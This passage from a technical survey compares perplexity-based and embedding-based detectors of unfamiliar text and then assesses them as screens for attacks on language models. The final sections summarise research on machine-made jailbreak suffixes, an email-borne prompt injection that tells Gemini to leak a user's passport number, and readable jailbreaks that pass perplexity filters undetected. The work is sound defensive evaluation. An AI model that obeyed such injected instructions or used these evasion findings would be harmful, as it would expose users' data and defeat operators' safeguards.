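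| GPT-2, largest version | 38.86 | 40.52 |
| Yi 6B | 37.35 | 39.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.86 | 38.00 |
| RoBERTa Large | 33.39 | 35.78 |
| Largest GPT-2 and RoBERTa Large together | 39.31 | 43.15 |

For single models, the gains are consistent but small, between 1.1 and 2.5 points. ELECTRA, a detector trained on labelled errors, reached 72.93. With Mistral 7B, oddballness beat low probability on all six datasets, which covered five languages. The gains were 1.0 to 1.4 points in English and 2.8 to 5.3 in Czech, German, Italian and Swedish. The top-k rule, which uses only a token's rank, did worse than low probability on all six.

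A stable threshold may matter more to an operator than the gains. Across those six datasets, the best oddballness threshold varied only from 0.79 to 0.95, while the best probability threshold varied fifty-fold, from 0.00006 to 0.003. An oddballness threshold is therefore more likely to work on new text without further tuning.

None of this tests whether oddballness identifies unusual prompts, and there are reasons to expect it to do so poorly. Repetitive text consists largely of the most probable tokens, which all score 0, so oddballness doesn't flag it even when its source is unfamiliar. The correction may also remove the signal from gibberish. If the predictor spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, any next token has a surprisal of 10.8 nats but an oddballness of 0. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that adversarial suffixes often raise the predictor's entropy. Their detector treats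 this as evidence of an attack, but higher entropy tends to lower the oddballness of an improbable token.

The counterpart in robotics is to divide each error by the size of error that the model expected. Domberg and Schildbach's simulated arm, which produced larger errors in normal movement than with a defect, showed the need for this. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitor a crane with a model that outputs both a forecast $\hat{o}_k$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_k$ for every reading $o_k$. Their error for each reading, averaged over the last $N=20$ steps, is

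$$e_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t-N+1}^{t}\frac{\lvert o_k-\hat{o}_k\rvert}{\hat\sigma_k}$$

If the load swings 2 centimetres away from its forecast position, the error divided by the predicted standard deviation is 2 when the model predicted a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and 0.5 when it predicted 4 centimetres. The detector compares these scaled errors with their distribution in normal runs. It also estimates properties of the crane, such as motor strength, and raises an alarm if either the errors or the estimates look unusual.

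Beddow and colleagues recorded 240 runs with a real crane, 80 normal and 160 with a collision or a weakened motor. They report average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and would be 0.17 for a random signal. The full system reached 0.93 with accurate motion tracking, against 0.90 for the best rival, and 0.77 with ordinary cameras, against 0.61. These results don't show how much the division contributed, because the estimates of the crane's properties also helped, especially with the noisier camera data.

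For text, the nearest equivalent is to subtract the entropy from the surprisal and divide by the surprisal's standard deviation, with the entropy and standard deviation computed from the predictor's own distribution. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, each improbable token lies 5.7 standard deviations above expectation. If all tokens are equally likely, the standard deviation is zero, so the divisor needs a minimum value above zero. In both fields, the correction relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so if the model becomes very uncertain in unfamiliar conditions, the correction shrinks the errors needed to detect those conditions.

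### Training the predictor on example outliers

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich change the predictor instead of the score. They continue its training on normal text and add a second collection of text as examples of outliers. On normal text, the predictor learns to give high probability to the token that comes next. On outliers, it learns to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. The quantity that training minimises is

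$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[-\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the predictor learned to do this perfectly on a source $q$, its divergence from that source would be $\ln|V|-H(q)$. Adding the entropy gives an expected surprisal of $\ln|V|$, whatever the entropy is. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is 9.21 nats even for the most repetitive text. The difficulty is getting the predictor to do the same on outliers unlike its examples.

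The text experiment used language models trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, with Wikipedia articles as the example outliers. The test outliers came from five kinds of web text that the models had not trained on. The word-level model scored stretches of 70 words, and the character-level model scored stretches of 150 characters. These are the AUROCs:

| Test outliers | Words, before | Words, after | Characters, before | Characters, after |
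|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.814 | 0.980 | 0.821 | 0.896 |
| Emails | 0.781 | 0.996 | 0.806 | 0.886 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.778 | 0.995 | 0.752 | 0.850 |
| Product reviews | 0.880 | 0.989 | 0.808 | 0.890 |
| Weblogs | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.689 | 0.792 |
| Mean | 0.812 | 0.992 | 0.775 | 0.863 |

At the threshold that catches 90% of the outliers, the word-level model's average false positive rate fell from 48.5% to about 1%. The character-level model's rate fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, so that model is still useless at that threshold despite an AUROC of 0.863.

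Some of the word-level model's rise to 0.992 may come from formatting that Wikipedia and web text share, since the usual version of Penn Treebank for language models lacks capitals and punctuation. Hendrycks and colleagues found in their text experiments that making the example outliers look more like the normal text improved detection significantly. Otherwise a model may learn superficial cues that separate the two training collections and fail on other outliers. For the character-level model, they converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and removed characters that don't occur in Penn Treebank, but they describe no such step for the word-level model. A test on newspaper articles from another publisher, in identical formatting, would show how much of the rise depends on content.

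The choice of Wikipedia in particular may matter less. In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews, and its average AUROC was 0.893 with Wikipedia as the outliers and 0.901 with books from Project Gutenberg. The variety of outliers mattered more. When they trained an image classifier, the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 78.5% with 10 categories of outlier to 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Artificial outliers made by adding noise to normal images did not help the classifier recognise other kinds.

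Outlier Exposure also partly solved the image problem that Nalisnick and colleagues had found. For PixelCNN++, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, the AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.158 to 0.758. For images whose pixels were each randomly set to one of two extreme values, it rose only from 0.442 to 0.565.

Using harder example outliers does not solve this either. In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the detector. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made detection of noise slightly worse. An operator who wants to catch both text from a similar source and gibberish would therefore need examples of both, or a separate score for gibberish.

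## Testing the score on text from unfamiliar sources

Testing a score requires two collections of text, one of normal inputs that the predictor has not trained on and one of unusual inputs like those the operator expects. The same score can look excellent or useless depending on the choice of unusual inputs.

### Building a fair test

The normal texts should come from the deployment itself, and how varied they are affects how well the score detects unusual texts. Arora, Huang and He report in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that a predictor trained on the sentence pairs of SNLI distinguished them from MNLI, a similar collection covering ten genres, with an AUROC of 0.967. When the predictor was trained on MNLI and tested on detecting SNLI, the AUROC was only 0.757, probably because a predictor that has learned ten genres makes large errors on fewer texts.

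The unusual texts should include every kind of shift that could plausibly occur. Earlier studies often paired collections made for different tasks, such as film reviews with sentence pairs about logical inference. Arora, Huang and He leave out these combinations because users usually know what a system is for.

Text length alone can determine the result. IMDB film reviews are a full paragraph long, while those in SST-2 are one or two sentences. With IMDB as the normal source and total log-probability as the score, the AUROC for SST-2 was close to 0. Averaging the log-probability over tokens raised it to 0.969. The plain likelihood score of Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with length.

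Two easy checks can expose such shortcuts. The first uses the number of tokens as the score. If that does nearly as well as perplexity, the test may mostly measure length. The second trains a simple classifier on word counts to tell the two collections apart. Arora, Huang and He trained one on 80% of their test data and call it an oracle, because its training data includes examples of the unusual texts. Its AUROC was at least 0.967 on all twelve of their background shifts, so individual words were enough to identify the source. Some of those words may reflect formatting rather than content. IMDB reviews, for example, contain leftover HTML tags.

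A mean over several datasets can also hide poor results on one of them. An average AUROC of 0.75 could come from three datasets at 0.75, or from two at 1.0 and one at 0.25. In the second case, the score would fail badly on one kind of input, and the operator would need to know which.

### Changes of style and changes of subject

Arora, Huang and He compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence as ways to detect unusual text. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the normal texts to measure perplexity, and they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model of about the same size, to sort those texts into the task's categories. The classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any category, and low confidence suggests that a text is unusual.

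They tested both scores on 14 pairs of datasets.

| Shift | Normal text | Unusual text | Perplexity, AUROC | Confidence, AUROC | Perplexity, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | 8.6% |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | 5.2% |
| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | 17.0% |
| Background | IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | 70.2% |
| Background | Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | 3.1% |
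| Background | Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 | 36.2% |
| Background | SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 19.1% |
| Background | SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | 14.7% |
| Background | RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | 62.5% |
| Background | RTE | MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 | 64.3% |
| Background | MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | 70.9% |
| Background | MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 93.2% |
| Semantic | News, 5 categories | News, 36 other categories | 0.602 | 0.789 | 88.5% |
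| Semantic | DBPedia, 4 categories | DBPedia, 10 other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | 78.3% |

Perplexity had the higher AUROC in eleven of the twelve background shifts, averaging 0.879 against 0.674 for confidence. Confidence had the higher AUROC in both semantic shifts, but two pairs are not much evidence, and perplexity had the better FPR95 on one of them, a set of Wikipedia descriptions called DBPedia. In half of the background shifts, catching 95% of the unusual texts meant flagging more than a third of the normal ones.

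Comparing SST-2 with Yelp shows why perplexity is good for detecting background shifts. People praise films and restaurants in much the same words, so a classifier trained on film reviews remains confident about restaurant reviews, and is usually right. But the rest of a restaurant review is about waiters and parking instead of actors and plots, and the predictor makes larger errors on many of those words.

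In the news pair, the normal texts come from the five most common categories of the news site HuffPost, and the unusual texts come from the other 36. The unusual texts are written in the same site's style, so most of their tokens are as predictable as usual. But none of the five categories fits them well, which lowers the classifier's confidence.

The paper also makes this argument formally. It divides the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the category $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't. The probability that an ideal classifier gives to a category is then

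$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The factor $p(\phi_b)$ is the same for every category, so it cancels, and a background shift can't affect an ideal classifier's confidence. The probability of the whole text, $p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, depends on both kinds of feature. Arora, Huang and He acknowledge that real text doesn't divide this neatly.

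Perplexity responds to a semantic shift, but variation in the other tokens can hide the change. Suppose a new subject adds 2 nats to one token in ten, which raises the mean surprisal by 0.2 nats. If token surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the mean over a 20-token text has a standard deviation of 0.67 nats, and the AUROC would be about 0.58. For a 200-token text it would be about 0.75, so new subjects are easier to detect in longer texts. A change of style that adds 0.5 nats to every token would give an AUROC of about 0.95 in a 200-token text.

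Two controlled experiments support this account. In one, the researchers appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to film-review sentences, using Wikipedia for the normal examples and online comments for the unusual ones. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added text got longer. In the other, detection by confidence improved as the researchers moved more news categories from the normal group to the unusual group.

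The advantage of perplexity on background shifts also depends on the classifier. When Arora, Huang and He used larger versions of both models, with about 350 million parameters each, confidence performed nearly as well as perplexity on IMDB and Yelp. They suspect that the larger classifier had also learned some background features. The larger models made little difference on the news pair.

A cleaner test of background shift compares five genres within MNLI: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. All the examples have the same task and format, so differences in those can't help separate the genres. Across the 20 pairings, perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.802, while confidence averaged 0.532, close to chance. Telephone conversations were easiest to detect. With Slate as the normal source, the AUROCs for fiction, government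 documents and travel guides were only 0.606 to 0.637. Perplexity was consistently better than confidence, but its average FPR95 of 61% is too high for flagging single texts reliably.

### Small edits and repeated phrases

Perplexity and confidence both generally failed on eight challenge datasets, which contain examples designed to expose a model's weaknesses. The normal text was IMDB in the first row and MNLI in the others.

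| Change | Shift | Perplexity, AUROC | Confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review minimally edited to reverse its verdict | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Sentences written from templates (HANS) | Background | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| Short phrase containing a negation added | Background | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Short phrase added once | Background | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| Short phrase added five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 |
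| One word misspelt | Background | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Sentence repeated with a word replaced by its opposite | Semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Reasoning about numbers | Semantic | 0.275 | 0.758 |

The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.775 on the edited reviews and at least 0.973 on every other dataset. Most of the changes were therefore easy to detect for someone who knew what to look for.

Repetition explains the worst perplexity results, and a two-sided test might catch some of the repetitive examples. Reversing the score would raise the 0.045 result to 0.955, but it would lower the HANS result from 0.983 to 0.017.

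Arora, Huang and He attribute other failures to the small size of the change. A short added phrase or a few edited words leave most of the text unchanged. The result for misspellings is harder to explain. Spelling errors usually raise perplexity, yet the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. The examples chosen for misspelling may have been easier to predict before the errors were added. Comparing each misspelled example with its original would settle this.

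Confidence failed for a different reason. Classifiers trained on MNLI learn that one sentence usually follows from another if they share many words. HANS contains pairs that break this pattern, so the classifier can be confident and wrong. An operator who uses confidence to detect unfamiliar text will miss inputs on which the classifier's usual cues still seem to work.

### The perplexity of a model's own output

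Ren and colleagues tested whether the perplexity of a summariser's or translator's output reveals an unfamiliar input. Unlike the input perplexity in the earlier tests, output perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it wrote itself, given the input and the output so far. Because the model generates likely tokens, its output can have low perplexity even if the input was unfamiliar. Their summariser, trained on BBC articles, often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is useless as a summary but probably easy for the model to predict.

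These models use an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. Only the decoder assigns probabilities to tokens, so measuring input perplexity would have required a separate predictor.

Ren and colleagues propose a score based on embeddings instead. A model represents each token internally as a vector, a list of numbers. Averaging the vectors from the last layer over all tokens gives one vector $z$ for the whole text, its embedding. The method fits a multivariate bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to the embeddings of normal texts and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding:

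$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The distance measures each deviation relative to the spread of normal texts in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the distance where normal texts have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 where they have a standard deviation of 4.

A second version, the relative distance, subtracts the distance to another bell curve fitted to general web text. It therefore works much like the likelihood ratio. These are the AUROCs for the summariser:

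| Unusual text | Output perplexity | Distance, input embedding | Relative distance, input embedding | Relative distance, output embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
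| Casual dialogues (SAMSum) | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The perplexity distributions overlapped heavily, and the CNN and Daily Mail summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the summaries of BBC articles. Output perplexity was fairly good at detecting Reddit stories, but all the embedding scores in the table beat it on every dataset.

For an English–French translation model, output perplexity had AUROCs between 0.343 and 0.657 on nine test sets. The relative distance of the input embedding had an AUROC of at least 0.798 on eight of them but failed on legal text, with 0.389. Legal text shared the largest fraction of its distinct words with the training data (48.8%), so it may have been too similar to that data to detect.

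*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated most of these tests. Output perplexity again did poorly for summaries, with a mean AUROC of 0.638 over four datasets. For translation, its mean AUROC over eight datasets was 0.723, compared with 0.459 on the same datasets in the earlier study. On computing texts, its AUROC rose from 0.343 to 0.913.

According to Hofmann and colleagues, perplexity performs better on translation than on summarization because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has acceptable summaries, so less of the perplexity comes from the choice among good outputs. This explanation fits their results but not the earlier ones. The translation model was trained for 100,000 steps in the new study and 2 million in the earlier one, which may partly explain the difference. Whatever the reason, an operator can't assume that a published AUROC will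 hold for another model trained on the same data.

### What perplexity adds when choosing which outputs to keep

A system can also use the scores to decide whether an output is good enough to show. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well each score predicted the ratings. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of summaries that the score and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order.

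| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, output embedding | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, by adding percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On BBC articles, the distance hardly predicted quality, while perplexity predicted it somewhat. On the casual dialogues, perplexity's correlation with quality fell to 0.068. The two scores therefore complement each other, since the distance indicates whether the input is unfamiliar and perplexity helps rank outputs when the input is familiar.

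The method adds each output's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 30th for distance scores 110. The system then withholds the highest-scoring outputs.

Combining scores also helped with translation. Over all datasets, the correlation with an automatic measure of quality was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for the relative distance of the input embedding, and 0.361 for the combination. Perplexity alone selected better translations than the distance did as long as the system withheld less than 65% of them, and few operators would want to withhold more.

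### Input perplexity against distances between embeddings

Hofmann and colleagues also tested input perplexity with Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters. They used the model's training data, the Pile, as the normal text. The Pile is a large public collection of text from many sources. The unusual texts were posts from the 4chan forum, companies' annual reports, articles about long Covid, clinical notes and tweets.

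Four rival detectors used Pythia's embeddings. One was the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far an embedding is from the closest embeddings of normal texts. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map normal embeddings close to a single point, and then scores a new text by its distance from that point. AP-OOD, the new method, learns which tokens to emphasise instead of averaging them all equally. The table gives AUROCs:

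| Unusual text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.556 | 0.880 |
| Annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Covid articles | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.734 | 0.864 |
| Tweets | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.693 | 0.867 |

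On average, perplexity beat every other method except AP-OOD, even though it needs no fitting beyond the language model itself. Its mean score of 0.776 is a poor guide to its performance on any of the five datasets. Perplexity separated tweets almost perfectly but did slightly worse than chance on annual reports. Annual reports contain much standard wording, which probably makes them easy to predict even for a model that has seen few of them.

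AP-OOD addresses the same problem as windowed perplexity. In a simplified example from the paper, every text has two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unusual texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them.

AP-OOD learns several directions $w_j$, and for each one it gives more weight to tokens that point in that direction. With $Z$ for the token vectors of a text and $\tilde Z$ for those of all the normal texts together, the basic version computes

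$$d^2=\sum_{j}\Big(w_j^{\top}Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top}w_j)-w_j^{\top}\tilde Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\tilde Z^{\top}w_j)\Big)^2$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how much the weights differ between tokens. In the direction (1, 1) with $\beta=1$, the two tokens of a normal text have values of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so their weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of an unusual text have a value of 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference is 3.7, so the detector can now distinguish the texts. With $\beta=0$, all tokens have equal weight, and the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance if it uses enough directions.

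The lead over perplexity is much smaller at a fixed false positive rate. Hofmann and colleagues report FPR95 under the opposite convention, so subtracting their figures from 100% gives the share of unusual texts caught when 5% of normal texts raise an alarm:

| Unusual text | Caught by perplexity | Caught by AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 27% | 12% |
| Annual reports | 13% | 9% |
| Covid articles | 31% | 60% |
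| Clinical notes | 35% | 43% |
| Tweets | 97% | 98% |
| Mean | 41% | 44% |

On 4chan posts, AP-OOD had a much higher AUROC than perplexity but caught less than half as many posts. On this evidence, an operator who can accept false alarms on 5% of normal texts has little reason to prefer AP-OOD, except for text like the Covid articles. AP-OOD also takes more work to set up. In the unsupervised tests, Hofmann and colleagues trained without outliers but used example outliers to choose the settings.

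### Do larger predictors change the result?

Pythia-160M is not much larger than the smallest GPT-2, so its results apply most directly to a small predictor placed in front of a larger target model. They don't show how a larger predictor would perform. Larger models usually predict both normal and unusual text better, and AUROC can go up or down depending on which improves more. A larger model's embeddings would also differ, so the ranking of the five detectors could change.

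Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that increasing model size alone helps little. They compared the plain likelihood scores of two sizes of Llama 2 on requests to an assistant. Going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters changed the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.965 on ROSTD, from 0.912 to 0.942 on SNIPS, and from 0.821 to 0.820 on CLINC150. These tests differ from the Pythia test in more than model size, because they involve mostly semantic shifts and use models that were not fine-tuned on the normal requests.

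*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) compared common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. A simple score based on the angle between embeddings did best. Much of the later work also focuses on embeddings. *Text-ADBench* (2025) compares ten detectors on embeddings from models that include Llama 2 and Mistral. In one comparison, averaging all the token vectors instead of using only the last one changed a Mistral model's mean result by more than a quarter. How a detector combines tokens therefore matters for embeddings as well as for surprisal.

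*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) supports the idea behind the score but doesn't test whether the score can detect unusual inputs. It uses perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement is to models such as Llama 3.1 8B. To check this measure, the researchers used OLMo, whose training data is public, and counted how often short word sequences from each statement occurred in that data. The counts correlated strongly with perplexity. Perplexity therefore reflects how well the training data covers a text's wording, but text from an unfamiliar source can still use common wording, as the annual reports may show.

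The largest models are harder to test this way. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these models are trained in several stages, so it is unclear which data should count as normal. Treating the deployment's own inputs as normal avoids this problem.

### Matching the score to the expected shift

| Expected change | Score to try first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New style, genre or platform, same task | Input perplexity, with a predictor trained on the normal texts | Arora, Huang and He, dataset and genre pairs |
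| New categories in a familiar style | Classifier confidence, or a likelihood ratio if there are no category labels | Arora, Huang and He, two pairs; Zhang and colleagues, assistant requests |
| Small edits or repeated phrases | A classifier trained on examples of the change | Arora, Huang and He, challenge data |
| Unfamiliar input to a summariser or translator | Embedding distance, with output perplexity to help rank the outputs | Ren and colleagues |
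| Text from outside a broad training collection | Input perplexity or AP-OOD, tested on each likely source | Hofmann and colleagues |

An operator who expects both style and subject to change can compute perplexity and confidence for each input and flag it if either score crosses its threshold. If each threshold flags 2.5% of normal inputs, the two together flag at most 5%. Each score then catches fewer unusual inputs than it would with a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, so using both is worthwhile only if they catch sufficiently different texts.

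## Setting a threshold and screening prompts for attacks

In most tests so far, unusual inputs were common, sometimes half of the total. Attacks are probably a small minority of the prompts sent to a public chatbot, so a detector that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use. This problem arises even for attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, the only kind this section considers.

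### When attacks are rare

Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks finds 900. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 prompts, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are real. With a false positive rate of 10%, it raises 100,800 alarms, and under 1% of them are real.

In general, if attacks make up a share $\pi$ of all prompts, and the detector has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

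$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

With a recall of 90%, this gives:

| False positive rate | 1 prompt in 100 is an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

Better recall hardly helps, because catching all 1,000 attacks at a false positive rate of 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the false positive rate has to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

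Measuring such low false positive rates takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent benign prompts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign prompts could therefore still have a rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms.

### Machine-made suffixes and ordinary prompts

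Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the GPT-2 perplexity of attacks and of a wide range of ordinary prompts. They generated 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests, using the attack-suffix search that Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year. The search ran against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and took 50 hours on one graphics processor. Alon and Kamfonas did not count prompts as attacks if they still ended in the search's harmless starting placeholder, and these had perplexities below 18. All the suffix attacks scored above 200, and nearly 90% of the examples scored above 1,000.

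The 174,923 ordinary prompts came from seven collections, including reading passages with questions, written instructions, requests about code and messages people had typed to GPT-4. Those in proper English generally had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. High perplexity occurred mainly in single words and short phrases taken from the middle of a conversation, particularly those containing other languages, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols.

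Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity, presumably because a single token has no earlier text to predict it from. An operator needs an explicit rule for these messages. In most programming languages, comparing an undefined number with a threshold gives "false", so without a rule they would pass by default.

Alon and Kamfonas handled the short phrases by also measuring the number of tokens. Many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were very short, whereas a suffix attack can't be very short because it contains a complete request followed by a long suffix. They trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, on perplexity and token count. Such a classifier can learn that a perplexity of 2,000 is unremarkable for three tokens but suspicious for forty. It works like a threshold that varies with length, so it can also account for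 perplexity varying more among short texts.

They used half of the attacks and 70% of the ordinary prompts for training, and divided the rest equally between tuning and testing. To choose the cut-off they used F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. In terms of attacks caught ($TP$), attacks missed ($FN$) and false alarms ($FP$), it is

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP}$$

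The test also included 23 human-written attacks from a set of 79 that their collector said had worked on GPT-4. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Rule | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | about 1% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | about 1 in 26,000 |

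The paper shows the false alarms on ordinary prompts only in a chart, but the F2 scores roughly determine their number. The classifier caught 355 attacks and missed 27, so its F2 score of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary test prompts. The estimates for the plain thresholds assume that those thresholds missed all 23 human-written attacks, and the estimate for the threshold of 400 also assumes that it caught nearly all the machine-made ones.

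Alon and Kamfonas consider a plain threshold inadequate because of these rates. If one prompt in 1,000 were a suffix attack, only about 9% of the alarms would be real at a threshold of 400, and between a fifth and a half at a threshold of 1,000. About 96% of the classifier's alarms would be real, but that estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single false alarm.

The classifier's false-positive rate would probably be higher in practice. Two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single collection of instructions, and only 4% came from real conversations, where the short, odd messages occur. Alon and Kamfonas say data closer to real use would be better. The attacks were also very similar, because they all added suffixes from one search to short requests. The classifier learned the typical length of these attacks as well as their perplexity, so it may miss the same suffix at the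 end of a long document, where the rest of the text would also lower the perplexity.

The classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks. Their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary prompts, so no perplexity threshold could have separated the two. The results table in the paper also lists 4 misses among the 359 machine-made attacks, but the text describes every missed attack as human-written.

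### Instructions hidden in an email

Attackers can also hide instructions in a document that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. This is called an indirect prompt injection. Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against such attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In the tests on Gemini 1.5, a user asked the model to summarise emails, one of which contained an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

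The researchers produced the hidden instructions with three automated methods. Beam Search adds strings of unrelated tokens that no person could read. Actor Critic and TAP produce instructions in readable language. The filter scored only the retrieved email, with a threshold that flagged 1% of benign emails:

| Attack method | Readable | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
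| Beam Search | No | 75% | 69% |
| Actor Critic | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Yes | 0% | 0% |

According to the technical report, this result is expected because the filter is suitable only for unreadable text. Of the window lengths the researchers tried for windowed perplexity, 20 tokens worked best. It caught 81% of the attacks without flagging any benign emails, and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The samples were probably small, since 90.5% is 19 out of 21 and the unrounded figure for Pro, 68.75%, is 11 out of 16.

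The window and the threshold may also have to change with the subject, because code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false positives.

The filter did much worse on the newer Gemini 2.0. Even though the attacks were not adapted to the filter, Beam Search still succeeded 97.8% of the time, Actor Critic 65.4% and TAP 99.8%. Part of the difference may come from how the results were measured. A detection rate is the share of attack texts that the filter flags, but an attacker can send the same successful text to many people. A filter that catches three texts out of four therefore gives little protection if the fourth works nearly every time. The technical report also warns that results for defences on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0, and recommends new tests for every version of a model.

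### Attacks in ordinary language

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do what its safety training should prevent. People write many jailbreaks by hand, and these usually read like ordinary text, such as a story in which a character explains something forbidden or a claim that the usual rules don't apply. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six published defences against such attacks, running 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

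Testing the perplexity filter with a ten-token window at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful attacks.

The result is less broad than 3,000 records suggests, because there were only 100 different prompts and a prompt that scores below the lowest of the five thresholds is also below the other four. If one fixed model computed the scores, the test amounts to 100 independent trials, and the filter could still catch as many as about 3% of such attacks. The thresholds, which ranged from 2 to 10, presumably apply to a ratio, because ordinary text usually has a perplexity above 10 and would otherwise have set off the filter constantly. The paper also mentions a "token-ratio heuristic" that filtered another 803 records without any score above the threshold, so it is hard to tell exactly what the filter did.

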